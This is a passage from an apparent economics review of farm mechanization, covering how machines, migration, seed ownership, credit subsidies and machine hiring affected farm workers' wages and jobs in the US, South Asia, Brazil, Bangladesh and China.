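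The farm families worked fewer days on their own land too. Their income from outside farming rose, though the size of that increase is uncertain, and their farm profits didn't clearly change. In a later draft, Caunedo and Kala estimate that the vouchers benefited the families as much as a 7.6 percent rise in consumption would, with two-thirds of the benefit coming from more leisure. Their 2021 draft estimate was 0.9 percent, so the figure depends a lot on the model. Neither estimate includes the effect on the women the families stopped hiring.

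### Why a lottery among farmers can't reveal the wage effect

Caunedo and Kala gave vouchers to some farmers in a village and compared them with farmers who got none. This is a good way to find out what a voucher does for the farmer who gets it, but it can't show how vouchers affect the village wage, because both groups hire from the same pool of workers.

If the vouchers reduced the need for weeders enough to lower the daily wage from 300 rupees to 285, farmers with vouchers and their neighbors would both pay 285. A researcher comparing the two groups would find no difference and could wrongly conclude that the machines had no effect on wages. The comparison would also understate how much farmers gained, since the neighbors' profits rose too. To see the fall in wages, the researcher would need to compare the village with one where the wage is still 300 rupees.

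Caunedo and Kala used 60 villages without vouchers to check whether the winners' neighbors had also started renting more machines, and found that they hardly had. Their main results compare farmers within the same village, which removes anything that affects a whole village equally, including its wage. Comparing villages might have revealed a change in wages, but only 13 or 34 farmers in each voucher village won one, so any change was probably small. Brownstone's trial is more informative about wages because he gave the program to whole villages.

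### Women's work across India

Farzana Afridi, Monisankar Bishnu and Kanika Mahajan studied the whole country in *Gender and mechanization* (2023). They used differences in how well soils suit farm machinery to separate the effect of machines from other changes. According to Brownstone's summary, fewer women were in the workforce in the districts better suited to machines, while men worked as much as elsewhere.

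This method is less reliable than a randomized trial because soil also affects which crops farmers grow, and some crops need far more of women's labor than others. The researchers have to rule out that explanation. But the result fits both trials, and it fits what Afridi and other colleagues found about droughts, which hurt women workers more than men because women have fewer other jobs to turn to.

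Workfare has not made up for the loss. Saha, Gulati and Bird (2025), in *Agricultural Mechanization and Gendered Structural Transformation in India*, used the staged introduction of India's employment scheme to show that even public works on this scale, aimed at rural women, did not offset the decline in women's workforce participation as the economy moved away from farming. Similarly, in Brownstone's simulation, workfare recovered less than one percentage point of the 6.3 percent fall in wages.

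Women may do better over decades. Italian rice growers began to give up hand transplanting in the 1950s, and Brownstone cites research that found more women in work and in politics in the old rice regions in the long run. The researchers credit the strong tradition of organizing that transplanters had before the machines arrived. Indian women who transplant within a single village may not have such a tradition.

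## Did machines drive people off the land, or did people leave first?

In Brownstone's trial the machines came first, because he decided which villages would get them. Historians seldom have such clear evidence. American farmers bought tractors and cotton pickers during the same decades in which millions of people left the countryside, so the two trends alone don't show which caused the other.

Whether the machines came first or the migrants left first affects how we judge what happened to the migrants. If machines took their work, the machines harmed them, and the people who gained from the machines arguably owed them something. If they left for better jobs, and farmers bought machines because they couldn't find anyone to hire, the migrants had mostly improved their lives and the machines did them little harm.

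Wages are a rough test, because they fall when machines push people out of farming and rise when better jobs draw them away. In the earlier example, a machine that cut the demand for labor by 10 percent lowered both the wage and the days worked by 6.7 percent. If a new factory instead hires away 10 percent of the workers, then with the same elasticities the farm wage rises by 6.7 percent and days worked fall by 3.3 percent. In the Philippine villages of the 1990s, wages rose while farmers used less labor, so people there seem to have left for something better.

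The test isn't foolproof, because each cause can set off the other. Farmers who buy machines to replace workers who left may then need fewer of the workers who stayed.

### Why scarce labor might bring in machines

Induced innovation is the economic idea that when one input becomes expensive, people look for methods that use less of it. The British economist John Hicks proposed it in 1932. Thirty years later the historian H. J. Habakkuk used it to explain why American manufacturers, who paid high wages, took up labor-saving machines so eagerly. Hayami and Ruttan applied it to farming. Americans had plenty of land and few workers, so they developed machines, while the Japanese had little land and many workers, so they developed better seeds and used more fertilizer.

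A business gains from any method that cuts its costs, whichever input the method saves. High wages are usually thought to steer inventors toward saving labor in particular because they raise the reward for it. A machine that saves 100 days of work is worth twice as much when a day costs $2 as when it costs $1. Acemoglu later showed that scarce labor encourages technologies that make an extra worker less valuable, such as a machine that takes over a task, but can discourage technologies that make workers more valuable, which might include a seed that needs a lot of weeding.

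"Innovation" here means both inventing a machine and buying one that already exists. Most of the good evidence from farming is about buying. To collect it, economists need cases where farms lost workers for reasons unrelated to machines. Two well-known cases come from the United States.

### The flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Much of this was cotton country, where white planters depended on Black sharecroppers and laborers. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Hornbeck and Naidu (2013) used the flood to find out what planters did when those workers left.

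Planters had tried for decades to stop their workers from leaving. Southern states made it illegal for one planter to hire away another's workers, or for anyone to be unemployed and without housing. Historians still argue about how well these laws worked. Planters also threatened their workers with violence and offered them protection from other white people's violence, which mattered a lot to people without civil rights.

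After the flood, Red Cross camps took in 45 percent of the Black population of the flooded areas in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. Powerful local planters in effect ran the camps. In one, Black workers had to work without pay and wear labor tags to get food. The National Guard whipped 21 men who tried to escape from a camp, and a Red Cross memo explained how plantation owners could apply to have "their labor" sent back. This treatment probably hurt the planters, since nobody who had been through it would trust their promises of protection. Families went to Chicago and other Northern cities, where *The Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, was listing jobs.

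Hornbeck and Naidu compared 163 counties in four states from 1900 to 1970 by how much of each had flooded. Before the flood, the Black share of the population had been changing at about the same rate everywhere. Between 1920 and 1930 it fell by 14 percent in flooded counties relative to the others, and it stayed lower for decades.

By 1940, farm equipment in the flooded counties was worth 46 to 81 percent more than if it had followed the trend elsewhere, depending on which differences between counties the estimate allows for. Few of the early purchases were tractors, with only about one extra tractor for every 25 farms in 1940, and farmers were also buying more mules. By 1970 there were about six extra tractors for every ten farms, and the average farm was roughly twice the size it would otherwise have been.

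The gap between flooded and other counties widened for years, so farmers replacing ruined equipment with better models doesn't explain it. Replacement alone would have put the flooded counties ahead at once, and the others would have caught up as their own equipment wore out. Living by a river doesn't explain the gap either, because counties near other big Southern rivers, which had no such flood, didn't pull ahead of counties farther away. The later figures are less certain because other changes had built up in these counties by 1950 or 1970.

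The total population of the flooded counties hardly fell, because white newcomers made up for the Black families who had left. Planters still had workers, but they had lost the ones they could pay least and most easily keep from leaving, and the replacements cost more.

The planters also didn't seem to think that the flood had pushed them into a better way of farming. Land prices didn't jump afterward, though they should have if buyers had expected mechanized cotton to be more profitable. Profits at the Delta and Pine Land Company, one of the country's largest cotton plantations, didn't rise either. The planters would rather have kept the old system, but they mechanized because it had become expensive.

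### Sending the braceros home

In the second case, the government removed the workers deliberately. From 1942 the United States let in Mexican farm laborers, known as braceros, on contracts that usually lasted six weeks to six months. The program grew to supply almost half a million workers a year. President Kennedy said it hurt the pay and job prospects of American farm workers. His administration made braceros much more expensive to hire in 1962, and the Johnson administration ended the program on December 31, 1964.

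Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, collected state records of braceros from government archives to see whether the policy had worked. They calculated that in a state where braceros were 30 percent of seasonal farm workers, wages should have risen by about 12 percent if growers had changed nothing, or by about 3 percent if growers had only bought more of the equipment they already used.

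In the six states that had relied most on braceros, including California and Texas, wages followed almost the same path as in states that had employed only a few. Wages in both groups rose more slowly than in states that had never employed braceros. The number of American seasonal workers didn't rise in the affected states.

California's tomato growers show why. A harvesting machine that roughly doubled what each worker could pick had been available since the late 1950s, but few growers had bought one. They adopted it rapidly as soon as the braceros left, while growers in Ohio, which the change didn't affect, did not. No comparable machine existed for crops such as lettuce, asparagus and strawberries, so growers planted less of them. Clemens and colleagues tracked six major crops without such a machine, and output of five fell sharply in the bracero states and stayed down.

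A hypothetical valley with 1,000 acres of tomatoes shows how wages can stay flat while the number of workers falls. Picking 100 acres by hand takes 20 workers for the season. Picking them by machine takes 10 workers and $10,000 in other costs. When the wage for a season is $1,000, both methods cost $20,000, so some growers pick by hand and others by machine. With 600 acres picked by hand and 400 by machine, the valley employs 160 people.

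Now the government sends 40 of the workers home. Any grower who has to pay more than $1,000 to replace them would be better off with a machine, so growers switch until machines pick 800 acres and 120 workers are enough. The wage is still $1,000. The price of the machine keeps it from rising until there are machines on every acre, which happens only when fewer than 100 workers are left.

One objection to this study is that Mexican workers may have come back without papers. But US officials registered more than 99.5 percent of the braceros who came in 1963 and 1964 as returning to Mexico, and border arrests didn't rise much in the next few years. Another is that growers may have stopped defending the program once they had machines, so that mechanization caused the program to end rather than resulted from its end. But Clemens and colleagues found from votes in Congress that support had collapsed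 only among members from states that didn't use braceros.

Neither check rules out a small rise in wages. The machine was also already available, so growers could switch to it. Growers who have no such machine and can't easily plant another crop may have to pay workers more.

People may have left first in the South before 1940, when no practical machine could pick cotton. Chapel and Hung (2024), in *The Great Migration's Impact on Southern Inequality*, studied counties that Black workers left between 1910 and 1940. To separate the effect of people leaving from the effect of whatever drove them out, they looked at where each county's migrants had gone before 1910 and how many jobs later opened up there. Counties ten percentiles higher in out-migration had Black wages about 13 percent higher in 1940, while white wages didn't clearly change. Those who left were more likely to be literate than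 those who stayed, which should have lowered the average Black wage. The paper is a preliminary draft and 13 percent seems large, but the direction makes sense because the remaining workers gain more when farmers have fewer ways to replace those who leave.

### When the machines came first

In the 1930s the order was often reversed. Until then, planters in the cotton South had been slow to adopt tractors because they needed to keep tenant families on hand for the fall picking. Few people expected that to change until someone built a machine that could pick cotton.

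It changed about fifteen years earlier than that. *Labor for the Picking* (Whatley, 1983) attributes the change to the Great Depression and to federal payments to farmers who planted less cotton. So many people were out of work that a landlord could dismiss his tenants, plow with a tractor and count on hiring pickers by the day at harvest. Studies by the sociologist Neil Fligstein and by the economists Depew, Fishback and Rhode (2013) also link the payments to the loss of tenancies.

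This doesn't fit the simple version of induced innovation, because here plentiful labor brought in the tractors. It also casts some doubt on how much of the later mechanization in the flooded counties came from the flood. Hornbeck and Naidu list the easy supply of wage workers in the Depression as one possible reason mechanization continued, although their results hold up when they allow for New Deal spending.

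*Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration* (Boone and Wilse-Samson, 2023) examines what happened to the people whom mechanized farms no longer needed. The American farm population shrank in the 1920s but grew by 2 million between 1930 and 1933, as people who had lost jobs in town went to live on farms, often with relatives. Nearly all the growth was in places with few machines, while heavily mechanized farm areas lost people.

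To separate cause from effect, Boone and Wilse-Samson used the slope of the land, since tractors work badly on hills. A county ten percentage points steeper than a typical rural county in the same state, a large but not unusual difference, gained about 5 percent more farm residents by 1935. They also matched 9.3 million men between the 1930 and 1940 censuses to see where they moved. Farm residents in flat counties were more likely than those in hilly ones to move to another county, but no more likely to stop living on a farm. Many moved from good commercial farmland to poor land where they could at least grow their own food.

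The slope of the land made a big difference to where the population grew between 1930 and 1935, but none in the 1920s, when there was plenty of work in the cities.

Flat land can grow a family's vegetables as well as hilly land can, so Boone and Wilse-Samson think people left flat land because they had no right to use it. Areas with many tenants lost the most people, and men who owned their farms were much less likely to leave the county. In the South, hilly land clearly attracted Black men, but the effect was not clear for white men. Of the Northern Black men who moved to farms in those years, two-thirds went to the South, the opposite direction from the flood refugees.

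Flat counties differed from hilly ones in more than tractor use. They also had bigger farms, hired more labor and sold more of what they grew, so the collapse of crop prices may have hit them harder whether or not they had machines. The estimates barely change after accounting for which crops each county grew. Still, the safest reading is that commercial farming as a whole, including its machines, displaced people during the Depression, which was a terrible time to be displaced.

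### The cotton picker

The mechanical cotton picker went into mass production in 1948, when Southern workers were leaving for well-paid factory jobs. Economists have argued for decades about how much of the decline in hand picking was due to the machine and how much to workers leaving. *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization* (Heinicke and Grove, 2005) divides the decline between the two causes for 1949 to 1964, when the amount of cotton picked by hand in the South fell by an average of 7.2 percent a year.

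They estimated how farmers' demand for pickers responded to the cost of machines and how workers responded to wages elsewhere. Machine picking got about 4 percent cheaper each year. After wages adjusted, that was enough to cut hand picking by about 3 percent a year, or 41 percent of the actual decline. Falling cotton prices, which made poor land not worth planting, accounted for another 24 percent, and higher wages outside farming accounted for about 11 percent.

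Inflation-adjusted pay for picking cotton also fell during these years, as you'd expect under the wage test if demand for pickers was falling faster than pickers were leaving. In the West, where hand picking declined by 18 percent a year, machines accounted for 31 percent of the decline and outside wages for 8 percent. The Western figures are less reliable because the first estimate implied that growers hired more pickers when wages rose, so Heinicke and Grove had to use a more plausible estimate from other research.

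So machines mattered more than outside jobs, but workers leaving may have helped make the machines cheaper. Work on cotton pickers had gone on for years, and Heinicke and Grove note that the labor shortage during and after the Second World War gave inventors a new reason to get one working. Some of the 41 percent may therefore be due to workers leaving first. No one has found a good way to measure how much, and I doubt the data for those years would allow it.

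### Where the leavers went

What happened to people who lost farm work depended a great deal on whether other employers were hiring. *Agricultural Productivity and Structural Transformation* (Bustos, Caprettini and Ponticelli, 2016) examines Brazil's adoption of soybeans engineered to survive weedkiller, which let farmers spray a field instead of tilling it and get by with fewer workers. Industry grew faster in areas where soil and climate made the potential gains from the seed largest, because workers whom farms no longer needed took industrial jobs.

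Brazilian farmers also began to grow a second crop of maize each year on the same land. This took more labor, and where it spread, workers stayed in farming. Higher-yielding seeds had a similar effect in the Indian districts that Moscona studied.

*Industrialization without Innovation* (Bustos, Castro-Vincenzi and colleagues, 2023) finds that the regions that gained most from the new soy industrialized, but productivity in their factories grew more slowly than elsewhere. Most of the people leaving the farms had little schooling and went into the industries that needed the fewest skills. According to an earlier version of the paper, these industries, which do little research, also drew workers away from innovative jobs in more advanced ones.

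Part of this is just averaging. Suppose 100 factory workers each produce $50 of goods a day and 50 farm workers each produce $20. If the farm workers move to factory jobs where they each produce $30, average output per factory worker falls from $50 to about $43, even though nobody produces less and total output rises. The loss of innovative jobs is more serious, because it could hold back a region's wages for years.

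In the American South, by contrast, many farm workers left the region altogether. *Time to Accumulate* (Yang, 2024) studies how this affected the places they left between 1940 and 1970. Like Chapel and Hung, Yang used the pull of Northern jobs, because more people followed a county's earlier migrants if those migrants had settled in places that later boomed.

Counties more exposed to Northern jobs ended up with fewer farm workers and more tractors, while their farm output changed relatively little. A county one standard deviation more exposed also had 8.2 percent more manufacturing employment between 1970 and 2010, relative to its starting level, and 13.6 percent more investment in manufacturing. Manufacturing payrolls rose by 15.4 percent, so pay per worker must have risen. Schooling didn't improve more in these counties, which suggests that the gains came from equipment rather than education.

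Yang's explanation is that machines can replace workers more easily on a farm than in a factory. When labor became scarce, farmers bought equipment and let more workers go, and local factories hired them. This combines the two stories, since people left first and machines then displaced some of those who had stayed.

He also built a model of the whole economy to estimate what would have happened if nobody had been able to move north. In the model, the migration had raised living standards by 3.2 percent in the South and lowered them by 0.4 percent in the North by 1970. By 2010 it had reduced farming's share of Southern jobs by about two percentage points, which was only around 7 percent of the total fall since 1940. If the model is roughly right, most of the South's shift out of farming would have happened even without the migration.

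## Which policies on seeds, credit and machines decided who could use them?

Planters and tomato growers could replace departing workers with machines only because engineers had already built the machines and the farmers could afford them. Governments paid for some of the research, and their loans, taxes and exchange rates changed what a farmer paid for a tractor.

### Who owned the seeds

Companies sold the tractors, but public institutes bred the wheat and rice and gave the seed away. Gotsch (1983), in *Mechanical Technology in Egyptian, Indian and Pakistani Agriculture*, traces the difference to whether companies could earn back the cost of research. Farmers have to buy each tractor, but they can save and share wheat seed, so a company that spent ten years breeding a new wheat might sell it only once in each village.

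Seed from the international centers was free, but a country needed a competent research service to get the full benefit. The centers bred plants that could be useful in many countries, and national research services tested them and adapted them to local conditions. Lipton and Longhurst thought a lot depended on this second step. In India, national scientists worked with the international institute for dryland crops, and better sorghum, pigeonpea and finger millet reached poor farmers in neglected regions. In Africa south of the Sahara, the international centers had spent more per person and per ton of food than anywhere else but had achieved little. Lipton and Longhurst blamed weak national research, which seldom served smallholders or poorer regions. National scientists also had to notice when a pest had overcome a variety's resistance and find a replacement.

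Hybrid seed's high yield fades if farmers replant the harvest, so they have to buy new seed every year, which made breeding profitable for private companies. Lipton and Longhurst worried that small farmers, who need small amounts of seed delivered on time each season, could fall behind permanently.

Like hybrids, patents can keep farmers buying new seed each year, but through law rather than biology. In 1980, in a case about an oil-eating bacterium, the US Supreme Court ruled that an inventor could patent a living organism. When Monsanto introduced its herbicide-resistant soybeans in 1996, it required farmers to agree not to save the seed.

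Suppose a new seed costs almost nothing to multiply and is worth anywhere from nothing to $40 a hectare, with farms spread evenly over that range. If the seed is free, everyone plants it and the average gain is $20 a hectare. If a company owns the seed and charges a single price, it earns most by charging $20, and half the farms buy it. Averaged over all farms, the company then gets $10 a hectare and farmers keep $5. The remaining $5 is lost because farms that would have gained less than $20, often those with the worst land, go without.

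In practice farmers have done better than that. The economists José Falck-Zepeda, Greg Traxler and Robert Nelson estimated that insect-resistant cotton produced a gain of about $240 million in 1996, its first year on the American market. US farmers got 59 percent of it, Monsanto 21 percent and the company that supplied the cotton varieties 5 percent. The remainder went to consumers and the rest of the world. First-year figures overstate farmers' longer-term share, since the price of cotton falls further as more of them adopt the seed. Monsanto might never have developed the seed without a patent, so it is sometimes fairer to compare the patented seed with no seed at all than with a free one.

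Ruttan wrote his 2002 paper to draw lessons from the Green Revolution for the debate over genetically engineered crops. He thought careful studies in the mid-1970s had largely answered the Green Revolution's early critics, but that their fears survived in popular books. He saw the same thing happening with engineered crops. European consumers and campaign groups were raising health and environmental worries that he considered unsupported by years of research, and farm interests in rich countries were using those worries to justify trade barriers. In his view, both controversies delayed useful seeds for poor countries and drew many scientists into assessing risks. He left open whether the assessment of engineered crops had been worth the effort.

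Ruttan concluded that the seeds reinforced whatever equality or inequality already existed. That fits the village studies fairly well, but two differences make it risky to apply to engineered crops. Ruttan does not discuss who owns the seed, and the seeds of the 1960s had no owner to pay. He also relies on the idea that better seeds create work, but herbicide-resistant soybeans reduced it in Brazil, so a seed can affect workers in much the same way as a machine.

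### Why free seed did not mean equal access

Where farmers had good irrigation, the new seed reached nearly everyone. In the three Pakistani districts that Ruttan cites, tenants had planted 70 percent of their wheat land with the new varieties by 1969–70 and owners 69 percent. But the seed was cheap compared with the other things a farmer needed: water, fertilizer, a loan to pay for the fertilizer, and someone to explain how to use it.

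Governments often held the interest on official farm loans below what other lenders charged, so more farmers wanted loans than there was money to lend, and officials had to choose among them. Lipton and Longhurst report that poorer farmers usually ended up with moneylenders, and that the bribes and favors farmers owed to petty officials rose as inputs became more valuable. Larger farms that got loans could also pay less for them. In Thanjavur, a rice district in southern India, interest on loans for growing rice fell steadily with farm size, from 13 percent for farms under 2.5 hectares to 9 percent for farms over 20.

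Small farmers in Thanjavur also had to sell quickly, and those with less than 20 acres got about 20 percent less for their rice than bigger farmers. Between 1965–66 and 1970–71, the price the smallest farms received rose 17 percent, less than inflation, while the price the largest received rose 48 percent. The largest group had only nine farms, so the exact gap isn't reliable.

Small farmers also faced practical obstacles. Shops in Sri Lanka, Kenya and Zambia seldom stocked cheap fertilizer in the 5- to 20-kilogram bags that suit a trial on a tiny plot. A large well costs less per unit of water than a small one, so when governments and private investors shifted from canals to wells, larger farmers got cheaper water. Small farmers could get around this by cooperating. Members of Mexico's *ejidos*, farms on communally held land, pooled their savings for irrigation equipment and adopted the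 new seeds more readily than small private farmers did.

The largest differences were between regions. Farmers in Mexico's Pacific North irrigated over half their land in 1960, compared with 15 percent nationally, and already earned over 50 percent more per person than the average Mexican farmer. The new wheat spread mainly there. The Indian Punjab irrigated 54 percent of its cropland in 1960–61 and 85 percent in 1979–80, while the share for India as a whole rose from 19 to 27 percent. Over roughly the same period, grain output grew 3.6-fold in the Punjab and 1.6-fold nationally.

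There was a reasonable case for starting with the best-watered land, because India was short of food and a rupee spent in the Punjab probably produced more grain than one spent in Bihar, at least at first. Cheap grain then helped poor people everywhere who bought their food. Lipton and Longhurst replied that the returns to research on irrigated land must have begun to fall, and that scientists tend to overrate the prospects of the problem they already work on. They also cite a comparison of 74 fast-growing Indian districts with 67 where farm output was shrinking. Yields in the first group were only 6 percent higher in the early 1960s, but 88 percent higher by the early 1970s. Naturally better land doesn't seem to explain the later gap, although districts with similar yields can still differ in groundwater or roads.

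Rice that depends on rain in fairly favorable lowlands made up 32 percent of Asia's rice outside China, and IRRI spent 31 percent of its 1977 budget on it. Dryland and deepwater rice got much less than their share. Lipton and Longhurst accepted that some of this shortfall reflected scientists' honest judgment of where research would succeed.

### Did tractors raise yields in South Asia?

A tractor can make money for a farmer by raising output, since it can prepare land better or early enough to fit in another crop. That leaves more food to share. It can also make money by doing the same work more cheaply than people and bullocks, but then much of the owner's gain is income that laborers and bullock owners lose.

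Binswanger (1978), in *The economics of tractors in South Asia*, gathered farm surveys from almost every farming zone of the Indian subcontinent and made their findings comparable. He found no good evidence that tractors had substantially raised yields or the number of crops grown in a year. Farms with tractors sometimes had better harvests, but they also tended to use more fertilizer. Tractors had mostly replaced bullocks and people. Lipton and Longhurst relied on his review when they dismissed as "special pleading" the claim that such machines don't displace labor.

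Tractors could most plausibly have raised output by letting farmers grow extra crops each year. *Tractor Mechanization in the Punjab* (1975) reports how much of their land farmers in Pakistan cropped over a year, with 100 percent meaning one crop on every field.

| | Bullocks | Tractors |
|---|---|---|
| Canal water only | 113% | 109% |
| Canal water and a tubewell | 129% | 162% |

With canal water alone, the tractor made no useful difference. Farms with both a tubewell and a tractor (some also kept bullocks) grew far more, which agrees with Ahmad's finding that a tractor gave a good return only on farms that also had a well. Their owners may have already been better farmers or had better land, so the tractor probably didn't cause the whole gap.

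Binswanger also argued in 1986 that machines would add little to growth in crowded countries such as India and Bangladesh, because he didn't expect jobs outside farming to make labor scarce there any time soon. Bhattarai, Joshi and colleagues (2017) show in *The Evolution of Tractorization in India's Low-Wage Economy* that tractor sales grew quickly anyway, even in states where wages were low. Indian farmers and contractors bought 63,000 four-wheel tractors in 1982 and 634,000 in 2014. Bhattarai and colleagues think the older studies gave too little attention to other uses of tractors, such as hauling goods to town and plowing for neighbors.

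He was wrong about how many tractors Indians would buy, but that doesn't overturn his findings on yields. Farmers buy a machine when it is profitable for them, and it can be profitable without increasing food production.

### When a machine pays its owner but not the country

Hayami and Ruttan criticized cheap loans and overvalued currencies, which can make a tractor cost a landowner far less than it costs the country. Suppose a tractor costs $5,000 abroad and lasts ten years. A dollar is really worth 10 rupees, but the government sells dollars to tractor importers at an official rate of 5, so the landowner pays 25,000 rupees for a machine that costs the country 50,000. He borrows the money from a state bank at 5 percent, although it would earn 10 percent elsewhere. Spread over ten years, the tractor costs him about 3,240 rupees a year and the country about 8,140.

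If the tractor saves 6,000 rupees a year in wages and bullocks, the landowner gains about 2,760 a year and the country loses about 2,140. The country's loss may be larger, because the laborers replaced may find no other work. If their wages make up half of the saving, the country saves only 3,000 rupees' worth of useful resources and loses over 5,100 a year.

Tax breaks have a similar effect. A landowner who pays tax at 30 percent and deducts the full 25,000 rupees in the first year saves 7,500 rupees in tax. Most small farmers earn too little to pay income tax, so they save nothing.

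Pakistan sold imported tractors at an official exchange rate that greatly overvalued the rupee, and Gotsch concludes from models of farms there that demand would otherwise have been much lower. According to Ruttan, laws that capped rents or protected tenants also encouraged tractor use. They gave large owners less reason to rent out their land, and a tractor let those owners farm it themselves with few workers to supervise. Lipton and Longhurst describe farm employers who faced rising labor costs and successfully lobbied for cheaper credit, fuel and tractor hire.

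Subsidies of this kind can also lead farmers to choose the wrong machine. In *South Asian Experience in Agricultural Mechanization*, Vyas (1982) noted that the region had many big four-wheel tractors, even though most of its farms were small enough for two-wheel ones.

The worst results came when governments combined cheap machines with insecure tenancies. In Chilalo, Ethiopia, about half of the 60,000 farm households were tenants when a Swedish-funded program began to promote better seeds in 1968. By 1971 landlords had evicted some 20 to 25 percent of the tenants. Those who stayed raised their real incomes by over half. Lipton and Longhurst blame the evictions on the Ethiopian government, which had heavily subsidized large machines, granted big private estates and broken its promises of land reform.

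### Cheap credit in Brazil

Brazil subsidized farm machines on a much larger scale. Its farm censuses counted about 8,000 tractors in 1950 and about 545,000 in 1980. In 1965 the military government set up a national system of rural credit, and during the 1970s many of its loans carried interest rates far below inflation.

If a farmer borrows 100,000 cruzeiros for a year at 15 percent while prices rise 40 percent, he pays back 115,000, which buys only what 82,000 would have bought when he took out the loan. The lender has in effect given him 18,000. This subsidy grew with the size of the loan, and the banks preferred borrowers who could pledge land, which sharecroppers and squatters did not have, so owners of large farms got most of it. The government also taxed farm income very lightly.

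Meanwhile, labor was becoming more expensive. A 1963 law gave farm workers many of the rights that urban workers already had, and many landowners responded by dismissing families who lived on their estates and hiring workers by the day. Cheap machines made that easier. Economists call a farm sector "dual" when large modern farms operate alongside smallholdings that have more workers than they can keep busy. *Modernization and underemployment in a dual agrarian sector* (de Souza, 2024) applies the term to these decades.

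It is hard to say how much of this the credit caused, because Brazilian cities were growing fast and attracted many people who would have left the land anyway. But the loans gave landowners a reason, at public expense, to replace workers with machines in a country where many people still needed the work.

### How small machines and hiring spread the benefits

The American tractor in the earlier example cost $300 a year and saved $3 an acre, so it paid only on farms of more than 100 acres. A farmer with 20 acres can still make it pay without buying out his neighbors if he also plows 100 acres for them and charges $2.50 an acre on top of fuel and his time. He saves $60 on his own land and earns $250 from the plowing, a total of $310, while his neighbors save 50 cents an acre.

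Gotsch noted that markets for hired tractors appeared quickly in most developing countries because a tractor can be driven to the customer. In India, by one national estimate, hired work made up 38 percent of tractor hours in 2001, and about 45 percent of farm households used a tractor at least once in 2011–12.

Bangladesh mechanized with much smaller machines. *Rural and Agricultural Mechanization* (Biggs and Justice, 2015) describes how the government first favored large canals and deep wells, then turned to shallow wells after independence in 1971. A Japanese aid program opened a training center for two-wheel tractors in the mid-1970s, but few farmers took up the Japanese machines. Chinese engines were cheaper and lighter, but the government restricted imports of them because it considered them inferior. They spread rapidly after it lifted the restrictions in the late 1980s.

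| Bangladesh | Two-wheel tractors | Shallow tubewells |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 200 | 3,045 |
| 1989 | 5,000 | 223,588 |
| 1996 | 100,000 | 325,360 |
| 2006 | 300,000 | 1,182,525 |
| 2010 | 400,030 | 1,425,136 |

At a workshop in Dhaka in 2013, many participants roughly estimated the number of two-wheel tractors at 600,000 to 700,000. The same kind of small diesel engine that powered these tractors could also drive a pump, a thresher, a boat or a rice mill, so its owner could earn money from it for much of the year. Owners plowed their neighbors' land for a fee and sold them water, and some groups of landless laborers also owned pumps and sold water. Gotsch had expected water markets to develop slowly because wells can't be moved, but millions of small plots in Bangladesh were close to a well. *Mechanization in Nepalese agriculture* reports that machines now prepare over 80 percent of the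 land in Bangladesh and under 50 percent in India.

Two-wheel tractors spread in a similar way in Northeast Thailand, where farmers had 40,000 in 1983 and 1.25 million in 2003. By then 47 percent of farm households owned one and 89 percent used one, so nearly half of the users depended on someone else's machine.

Governments helped determine whether workshops built small machines. Indian steel mills sold pig iron to workshops at subsidized prices, and Gotsch reports that Indian farmers paid half as much for a small pump as Pakistani farmers did. The Indian Punjab also had many medium-sized farms whose owners could afford simple equipment. After a record wheat harvest in 1968, some of these farmers reportedly began pushing the crop through fodder choppers, then added a steel housing and later a fan, producing a cheap thresher. Large landowners made up more of the market in Pakistan's Punjab,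 where workshops were slower to build machines for small farms.

Most farms in China are around half a hectare, far too small for their own combine harvester, yet by about 2012 machines cut roughly nine-tenths of the country's wheat. Crews with combines follow the ripening crop from province to province and charge by the area they harvest. *An Evolving Paradigm of Agricultural Mechanization Development* (Diao, Takeshima and Zhang, 2020) includes a study of these businesses in Peixian, a county in eastern China where many of them are based.

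Travel makes a combine affordable because wheat in any one place ripens within a couple of weeks. Suppose a combine costs $12,000 a year to own and harvests 10 hectares a day. Owning it costs $120 a hectare if it works only the ten days when wheat is ripe near home, but $30 a hectare plus the cost of the journey if the crew follows the harvest for 40 days. Crews can do this only if local officials elsewhere let them onto their roads and fields, and the Chinese government encouraged officials to do so.

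Renting machines lets small farmers keep up with large ones, but it doesn't protect the laborers they employ. A machine that every farmer can rent may displace more laborers than one that only large owners can buy. In Brownstone's trial in Telangana, rented machines lowered the pay of women who transplanted rice.

### The tomato harvester

California's mechanical tomato harvester raised the question of whether the public should pay for a machine that puts people out of work. Jack Hanna of the University of California bred a tomato that ripened all at once and was firm enough to survive the machine. University engineers led by Coby Lorenzen designed the harvester, and a private company built it. Growers adopted it as soon as the braceros, Mexican guest workers, had gone.

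In a 1970 study, the economists Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler compared the savings in harvest costs with what the university and the manufacturer had spent on research, and found a gross return of around 1,000 percent. They found that the return would still have been very good if the winners had compensated the displaced workers for their lost wages. A later survey of research returns converted their results into annual rates of 37 to 46 percent without compensation, and 16 to 28 percent if workers had received half of what they lost.

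If a machine saves growers and consumers $10 million a year and costs workers $6 million in wages, the winners could repay the workers in full and still have $4 million. Economists often treat this as enough to call a change an improvement. But nobody repaid the workers, so the result shows only that the harvester could have made everyone better off.

It is also hard to know whose losses to count. Washington had already decided to send the braceros home, so they would have lost those jobs even without the machine. Without it, growers might also have planted fewer tomatoes, as they did with lettuce and asparagus, leaving less work for everyone else. But later versions needed fewer and fewer people to sort the fruit.

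Small growers also lost out. Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) reports that the harvester cost over $50,000 and that the number of California tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Tomatoes are heavy and spoil fast, which limits how far a machine can usefully travel between farms, and canneries preferred growers who could deliver large loads on schedule.

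In 1979 California Rural Legal Assistance, a legal-aid group, sued the university on behalf of farm workers and small farmers. It argued that the university had misused public money and that agriculture professors who sat on the boards of large agribusiness companies had a conflict of interest. The university's defenders replied that consumers gained from cheaper tomatoes and that courts shouldn't choose research topics. In 1987 a trial judge ordered the university to set up a process to ensure that its federal research money served small farmers, among others. An appeals court overturned the order in 1989.

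Lipton and Longhurst objected to IRRI's foreign-aid-funded work on a rice thresher and its tests of commercial weedkillers, because both could take work from some of the poorest people in Asia. They did not oppose labor-saving machines that made more food available, or those meant for places where poor families mostly farm their own land. But where land was scarce and many people lived by wages, they thought publicly funded scientists should leave labor-saving research to companies and work on crop varieties that ripen at different times, so that the same workers could harvest more.

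## Which policies on land, jobs and farm income spread the gains?

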